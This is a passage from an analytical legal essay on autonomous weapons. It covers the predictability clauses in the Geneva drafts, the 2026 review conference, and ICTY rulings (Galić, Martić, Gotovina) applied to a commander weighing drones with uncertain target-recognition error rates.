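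The number of weapons this would ban depends on how precisely the operator must predict the outcome. If operators must know which object a weapon will strike, the prohibition covers both the radar-hunting loitering weapon described earlier and a drone that uses the scattered-error recogniser. If they only need to know the type of target and the error rate, it might cover neither.

The ICRC's proposal goes beyond the draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, but Israel and the United States objected even to that ban. Israel wanted to delete the reference to anticipation. It argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess civilian harm from the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeable effects a separate condition for using a weapon. Its delegate said that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States was willing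 to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a new prohibition that it thought existing ones already covered. Austria replied that the clause fully reflects existing law.

Israel is right that no commander can foresee everything. The clause partly allows for this, because under it people must anticipate effects only "as required by" the law of war in the circumstances. But Israel also objects that the law contains no such requirement, so those words cannot settle the dispute.

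The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers may become a lawful target for a time, but it could return to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change status. The December draft included a provision for states to restrict the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier form of this rule, but the July draft dropped it. The ICRC (2026) warns in a position paper that a trend towards looser limits on where states use these weapons, and against what, could erode existing legal protections.

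This restriction would make attacks more predictable without anyone having to understand the model. It would not prevent recognition errors, though. A commander who orders a drone to attack only tanks complies with the rule, but the drone may still mistake a bus for a tank.

### Whether any clause sets a measurable threshold

| Subject | US directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Geneva draft and chair's suggestions, summer 2026 |
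|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing behaviour | "Sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated | People can "adequately" anticipate and control effects | "Adequately predictable and reliable" functions; chair removes "adequately" and adds effects |
| Explaining behaviour | "Relevant personnel" can explain the technology | Understandable controls, but no clause on explainability | Explainable and traceable functioning |
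| Testing | Realistic, against an adapting enemy | Includes realistic simulations | Realistic and variable surroundings; chair removes "realistic" |
| Reviewing changes | If they "substantially differ" from what officials approved | If they have a "significant impact" | If they have a "substantial impact" |

None of these clauses contains a number, so two officials could apply the same words very differently. One might have "sufficient confidence" in a recogniser that raised no false alarms on 60 harmless vehicles, while another might insist on 3,000. By the earlier rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent after the first test and about 0.1 per cent after the second. In a district with 1,000 harmless vehicles, those rates would mean about 50 false alarms and about one, respectively.

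The limits on time, area and number of attacks come closest to a measurable standard. If a commander sets them at ten minutes, four square kilometres and two attacks, an inspector can check the drone's log to see whether it stayed within them. No comparable standard exists for recognition errors. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. It also calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts of a weapon and, for the AI, testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice.

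A single maximum error rate for every weapon would be a mistake, because a false-alarm rate that is tolerable in empty ocean could be disastrous in a town. The directive sensibly says that the standard of testing should reflect the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A better rule would require each state to set a maximum error rate for each weapon before testing begins, along with the conditions and the number of trials. Legal reviewers, and later investigators, could then check the results against that rate. The state could keep the figures secret from its enemies.

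A threshold for predictability would also have to test operators, because an error rate describes only the machine. Testers could show trained operators 100 new images and ask them which ones the recogniser will get wrong. A state could then decide how many of the errors operators must predict before they may use the weapon, and repeat the test after each update.

### The November 2026 conference

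The expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript from the following week. In a separate United Nations transcript, however, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond the existing law of war, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

The convention's five-day review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was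 still possible.

Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference chose "develop". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC also regretted the outcome and urged states to act on a UN resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in October.

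The group's two years run until late 2028. NSPM-11 sets an annual review schedule, so the Pentagon should have reviewed its directive at least twice more by then.

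## The reasonable commander and weapons with uncertain error rates

The law of war already limits how a commander may use a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, whatever the Geneva talks produce. No publicly known court ruling deals with a machine-learning model that chose a wrong target, but judges have ruled on rockets and artillery that missed their targets.

### Duties before and during an attack

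The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has not ratified it, but US policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

Article 36 requires a state to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

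Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 51(5) adds the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the harm to civilians that "may be expected" from it is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.

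Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" is a flexible word, but Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's journal, argues that these rules are still clear standards of conduct, worded to allow for honest mistakes.

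A speaker at a Sanremo conference described the duty of precaution as continuous (IIHL, 2021). The duty usually lasts until the attack and sometimes into it. It falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, the only precautions left are those taken before launch, such as a time limit.

### The test in Galić

Major General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years during the siege. In December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over the sniping and shelling of the city's civilians.

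The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) summarises the judges' test for proportionality, which is the reasonable commander standard. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making "reasonable use" of what was known at the time, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

Under this standard, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, not on what happened. If a drone hits a bus, that alone does not prove the launch was unlawful, and a careless launch does not become lawful because the mission had no errors. In one of the Sarajevo shellings, half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the planned attack had clearly threatened excessive harm to civilians.

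A commander cannot benefit from leaving a test report unread, because the standard requires "reasonable use" of the available information. But if a supplier or tester withheld the report, the standard does not count it against the commander, because the commander did not have that information.

In the parts of the judgment reprinted in the ICRC's *A. Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion*, the judges also say that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. They give no percentage for how likely this must be. A recogniser's score of 0.95 could support a reasonable belief if its scores are well calibrated for the conditions of use, but not if the commander knows that most of its alerts in the district are false.

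### Rockets on Zagreb

In May 1995 Milan Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia. After Croatian forces attacked part of it, he ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May. The rockets killed seven people and injured at least 214.

The rockets came from an M-87 Orkan, which fires unguided rockets. ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007) reports that each rocket carried 288 bomblets, each of which released 420 steel pellets that could kill at up to ten metres. The crew fired from about 50 kilometres away, the limit of the weapon's range, where a rocket could land a kilometre from its target in any direction. If rockets fell evenly over a circle of that radius, one in 100 would land within 100 metres of the aiming point.

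The defence pointed out that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry and the airport. The judges held that this made no difference because the Orkan could not hit specific targets at that distance.

The judges called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", partly because of the distance from which the crew had fired it. They also noted that it is mainly used against soldiers and armoured vehicles. One could therefore argue from the ruling that an army could lawfully fire it at tanks on an empty plain. Likewise, a target recogniser might be lawful over a desert but indiscriminate over a town.

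*Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report on explosive weapons by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses the Orkan under the heading "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". Nobody could predict which street a rocket would hit, but anyone who knew the range could foresee that the rockets would scatter over the city. The judges counted that knowledge against Martić and added that by the second day, media coverage had put the effects beyond doubt.

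If six of a commander's 20 drones hit the wrong vehicles when the supposed error rate is 5 per cent, either something very unlikely has happened (about 3 chances in 10,000, if errors are independent) or the supposed rate is wrong for that place. A reasonable commander would stop relying on that rate before the next launch.

The case was easier to decide than most drone attacks would be, because Martić had said on the radio that he ordered the rockets as retaliation and had threatened further attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. A commander who sends drones after tanks, by contrast, has a lawful aim. The summary gives no figure for how large a weapon's error can be before it is too large for such an aim.

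### The 200-metre margin

In August 1995 the Croatian Army retook most of the Krajina. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation, and his artillery shelled Knin and three other towns. The trial judges tried to infer the gunners' targets from where the shells had landed. They assumed that any shell that fell within 200 metres of a lawful target had been aimed at it, and they treated shells that fell farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years.

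ICTY's *Judgement Summary* reports that all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges were wrong to adopt the 200-metre margin, because no evidence in the trial judgment suggested that figure. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reprints their discussion of the witnesses' estimates.

| Witness | Estimated error | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Konings | 18 to 60 metres | Based on firing from 14.5 km; the Croatian guns were 18 to 27 km away where the court knew the distance |
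| Rajčić | 70 to 75 metres | Covered only one type of gun and apparently left out wind and temperature |
| Leslie | 400 metres | Did not explicitly allow for wind and temperature; the trial judges rejected it |

Konings had warned that accuracy falls with distance, so applying his figures to guns farther away meant going beyond the conditions they came from. A force does the same when, before a mission in a forest, it cites the score a recogniser achieved in the desert.

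The choice of margin mattered a great deal. Gotovina argued that only 13 of the recorded impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin. The prosecution replied that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified lawful target, too far to fall within any reasonable margin.

The appeal judges voted three to two to overturn the finding that the shelling was unlawful and to acquit Gotovina. The majority held that without a reliable estimate of error, even distant impacts left reasonable doubt, because the gunners might have been shooting at moving army vehicles. According to SENSE Centar, an archive of reporting on the tribunal, Judge Carmel Agius pointed out in his dissent that at least 900 shells had fallen on Knin in a day and a half, at least 50 of them 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target. He also noted that Rajčić, Gotovina's own artillery commander, had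 put the error below 200 metres.

The dissent is persuasive about the most distant shells. An unsupported margin of error is a poor reason to convict, but rejecting it does not make every possible margin equally likely. The majority's method does protect defendants from being convicted on a number that judges made up.

The ruling gives forces an incentive not to measure their weapons' errors, because a prosecutor then has less evidence. But the appeal judges were deciding whether the prosecution had proved a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A commander planning an attack has to do everything feasible to verify the targets, and cannot meet that duty by saying that the error rate is unknown. A drone's log may also make the prosecutor's task easier than it was in the Knin case, because it can show which object the software selected.

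### Twenty drones

Suppose a commander wants to send 20 drones into a valley where enemy tanks are moving among civilian lorries and buses. Each drone chooses one target and attacks it. In tests, 5 per cent of the drones' choices were wrong. At that rate, the commander could expect one wrong target. But the tests did not include some of the vehicles in the valley, and the evidence is consistent with any error rate from 1 to 30 per cent.

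| True error rate | Expected wrong targets | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 8% |
| 30% | 6 | 99.9% | 96% |

The last two columns assume that the drones err independently. All 20 run the same model, though, so if one mistakes a bus for a target, the others may too. At the extreme, the model might work perfectly on 19 missions out of 20 and choose only wrong targets on the remaining one. The average would still be one wrong target per mission, but the commander would be risking 20 wrong targets in a single mission instead of a few separate errors.

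It is also unclear which rule covers these errors. Lawyers usually apply proportionality to civilians near a military target, but here the drone mistakes the civilians' vehicle for the target. A commander could treat this purely as a question of verification. It seems better to count the expected errors as part of the harm from the whole mission, because the commander can foresee them and the passengers die just as bystanders would. The tribunal in Galić did not decide that point.

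If each vehicle struck in error carries ten civilians, the expected deaths are 2, 10 or 60, depending on the true error rate. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank can justify. Suppose the commander and the legal adviser judge that the attack would be excessive if they expected more than 20 civilian deaths. The mission is then acceptable at error rates up to 10 per cent, which includes the 5 per cent case but not the 30 per cent case.

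The commander therefore needs to know only whether the error rate is above or below 10 per cent. With a day to spare, a crew could fly unarmed drones over the valley and have people check each vehicle the software chooses. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, 30 separate choices without an error would put the rate below about 10 per cent. This test is demanding, because a weapon with a true error rate of 5 per cent would pass it only about one time in five. If an error appeared, the crew would need more flights.

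When such a check is feasible and the result could change the decision, the commander has good reason under Article 57 to make it before launching. If the attack would be acceptable even at an error rate of 30 per cent, perhaps because civilians have left the valley, the commander can launch without narrowing the range, provided no equally useful method would put fewer people at risk. If the attack would be excessive even at 1 per cent, more testing cannot justify it.

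The hardest case is when the tanks will reach a town in an hour. Sending five drones instead of 20 reduces the expected harm, but it also reduces the number of tanks destroyed, so the balance hardly changes. Sending five first and examining the results helps more, because the commander can stop after a bad start. Keeping the drones to a stretch of road without civilian traffic also improves the balance. If none of this is possible, the commander has to take the 30 per cent figure seriously. Choosing the 5 per cent figure because it permits the attack would not be a reasonable use of the information available.

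The commander may also want to rely on the weapons review. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, subject to any limits in the review or the instructions for use. But he adds that a reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and that a change in those circumstances calls for further legal advice.

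If the reviewers had tested vehicles like those in the valley, the commander could reasonably use their 5 per cent figure. Once the commander knows they did not, the figure is no longer a sufficient basis for estimating the error rate there. Reviewers also cannot decide whether a particular attack is proportionate, because they do not know how many buses will be on the road that morning.

### How much the commander has to understand

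One view is that people must be able to understand something of how the model works. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on opaque weapons, defends a moderate version. It concludes that a weapon whose AI cannot be interpreted at all is inconsistent with states' duties, though it does not ask a commander to follow every calculation. Many of those duties depend on foreseeing what a weapon will do and explaining why it did it. The article therefore urges states to build in interpretability during development.

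Boothby's point that a system may give right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer, supports this view. However, commanders have always used weapons whose physics they could not explain, and Wood's argument that they need to know when a system works, not how, applies here too. The comparison with older weapons is imperfect, because an engineer can explain a missile's fuse, but even the developers of a deep network may be unable to say why it mistook a bus for a tank.

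A less demanding view is that the commander must know the weapon's effects and limits. The United States took a similar position in Geneva when it spoke of understanding capabilities, limitations and expected effects. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue on moral grounds that a user should not deploy a system without at least a minimal grasp of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious those would be. They add that even a user with this understanding should normally prefer a person or a more transparent system, unless the opaque one clearly improves matters.

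Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that gets used up. In their example, a commander can cope with the enemy's present build-up but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then hand one narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system to save her attention for decisions that need it. This makes sense for missile defence, but she has to assess her own exhaustion, and a tired commander may be bad at that. Wood and Rebera accept that character and training matter and that rules cannot settle the question. A force could still set the conditions for such a handover before the battle, while its officers are rested.

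The main objection to this view is that nobody fully knows the limits of an opaque model. Wood and Rebera concede that users who do not know what mistakes could occur may be unable to set suitable restrictions. They fall back on cautious use, with tight limits on time and place. In the valley, that works only if the commander can find a road without buses.

Boothby's position on weapons reviews can support a third view, that a commander needs to know only that a competent institution has approved the weapon and under what restrictions. This view has a practical advantage, since a captain cannot repeat months of testing and an army that required every officer to do so could not fight. Boothby also suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI. Commanders would then know what the approval means.

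Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on military doctrine to reach a similar view in *Meaningful Human Command*. They expect the human role to move from controlling machines to commanding them. Under mission command, which many Western armies practise, a commander states the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, then trusts subordinates to work out the details. The commander need not know how a lieutenant thinks, but that trust depends on the lieutenant's competence at the task, and the commander can question a lieutenant who seems to have misunderstood. A commander cannot question a drone that is out of radio contact, and institutional approval is little evidence of the drone's competence in terrain where it has not been tested.

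Of these three views, knowing the weapon's effects and limits best fits the Galić standard, because the judges asked what casualties a person could have expected. Approval of the weapon is useful evidence about those casualties. Understanding the model is too, especially where there has been little testing. But neither can replace an estimate of casualties for the place and time of the attack.

Some philosophers go further and argue that no knowledge a commander could obtain would be enough. Wood and Rebera list Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) among the main writers on "responsibility gaps". Matthias argued that people cannot fairly answer for a learning machine whose behaviour they could not predict or control. Sparrow argued similarly that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, that nobody can fairly answer for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous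 weapon, and that using one is therefore wrong.

The argument has force when a weapon makes a kind of error that nobody had reason to expect, but it is weaker when the errors have a known rate. A gunner cannot foresee which shell will stray, but courts can still hold a commander to account for firing a weapon that scatters too widely over a city, as the judges did in Martić. A commander who launches drones with a well-tested error rate of 5 per cent similarly chooses to impose a known risk.

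A defender of the responsibility-gap argument could reply that shells scatter according to well-understood physics, whereas a recogniser's error rate can jump from 5 to 30 per cent because of a new type of bus. This is a good reply, and it shows that the size of the gap depends on the evidence about a weapon's error rate. For weapons that keep learning in use, that evidence may never be good enough. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) states that such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that a state needs before it may field them.

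### When refusing a weapon costs lives

Refusing to use an opaque weapon can also lead to civilian deaths. *Algorithmic fog of war* reports the common argument that if software is faster and more accurate than people, it will cause less unintended harm. Some proponents add that many human violations come from emotion, irrationality or bias.

Suppose that human pilots working under jamming would choose a wrong target 12 per cent of the time, and that drones would do so 5 per cent of the time. In twenty attacks, the pilots would choose 2.4 wrong targets on average and the drones would choose one. A commander who refused the drones because nobody could explain them would be accepting an average of 1.4 extra wrong targets. The duty to choose the means of attack that minimise civilian harm could then be a reason to use the drones.

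The conclusion changes if the drones' true error rate is above 12 per cent, which is consistent with the evidence from the valley. Suppose the commander thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the rate is 1 per cent and a one-in-five chance that it is 30 per cent. The average is 6.8 per cent, or about 1.4 wrong targets, which is still better than the pilots. But there is a one-in-five chance that the drones' error rate is high enough to make six wrong targets normal for a mission. The commander cannot judge whether that risk is acceptable from the average alone.

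The pilots' error rate must also come from similar conditions, since people make more mistakes when they are tired or the picture is poor. And a cheaper, more accurate weapon may lead a force to attack more often. Sixty drone attacks with a 5 per cent error rate would hit three wrong targets, more than pilots would hit in 20 attacks, though the drones would presumably destroy more tanks too.

Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, and probably make more of them as war speeds up. He thinks the important difference is that we can identify and understand people's mistakes, but may not be able to do so with a machine's, at least not in time to learn from them. This is only partly true. A pilot may not know or admit why he fired, while investigators can rerun an unchanged model on the same image. But a faulty model, unlike a bad pilot, can repeat its mistake across a whole army before anyone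 notices.

These points weaken the case for a blanket refusal more than they support using opaque weapons. Almost any new weapon looks humane when compared only with the worst alternative, and the commander may have other options, such as using drones that need a person's approval for each target or waiting until the tanks leave the traffic.

### Criminal, state and moral responsibility

If one of the 20 drones hits a bus, a criminal court would consider the commander's state of mind. The Galić judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that ordinary negligence is not enough. They took recklessness to mean accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will.

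A literal reading of that definition would cover anyone who fires artillery near a road, because there is always some chance of hitting a civilian. The judges' test for disproportionate attacks is more workable. The prosecution must prove that the commander launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances in which excessive casualties were to be expected. A commander who relied on a sound 5 per cent figure would probably be innocent. One who knew about the untested buses and had time to check, but attacked without caring what a check would show, would be much more likely to be guilty.

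The liability of a commander who never read the report is less clear. According to the tribunal's summary of Galić, the prosecution must show that the attacker was aware of the victims' civilian status. But the judgment itself says "was aware or should have been aware", which sounds much like negligence, which the judges had just excluded. Other courts may require more. Another judgment, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a database of international criminal law, left open whether anything less than direct intent is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In a comment on attacks against protected buildings, the Network suggests that recklessness may not be enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court.

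The passengers' families may therefore see no one convicted, even if several people were careless. State responsibility offers a partial remedy. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A claim against the state could rest on a review that ignored buses, a failure to test an update and a commander who did not check, without finding any one officer guilty.

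But Article 91 requires a violation. If every official acted reasonably and the drone made one of the errors expected from the tests, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the families would have no right to compensation under that article. A state could still choose to pay, and it would have good reason to, since it decided to accept the errors and the passengers had no say.

Moral responsibility does not depend on a conviction or a violation. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never its responsibility, which people can redistribute but not eliminate. They are right, but a duty shared among a developer, a tester, a reviewer and a commander can end up belonging to nobody in particular. The people involved can prevent that by recording, before the launch, who accepted the 5 per cent rate, for which conditions, and who decided that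 the valley was similar enough.

It would be unfair to blame the commander as if they had chosen to hit the bus. But they chose to send 20 drones into traffic when they expected one to go wrong, and they owe the families an account of that choice, even if it was lawful and most reasonable commanders would have made it.
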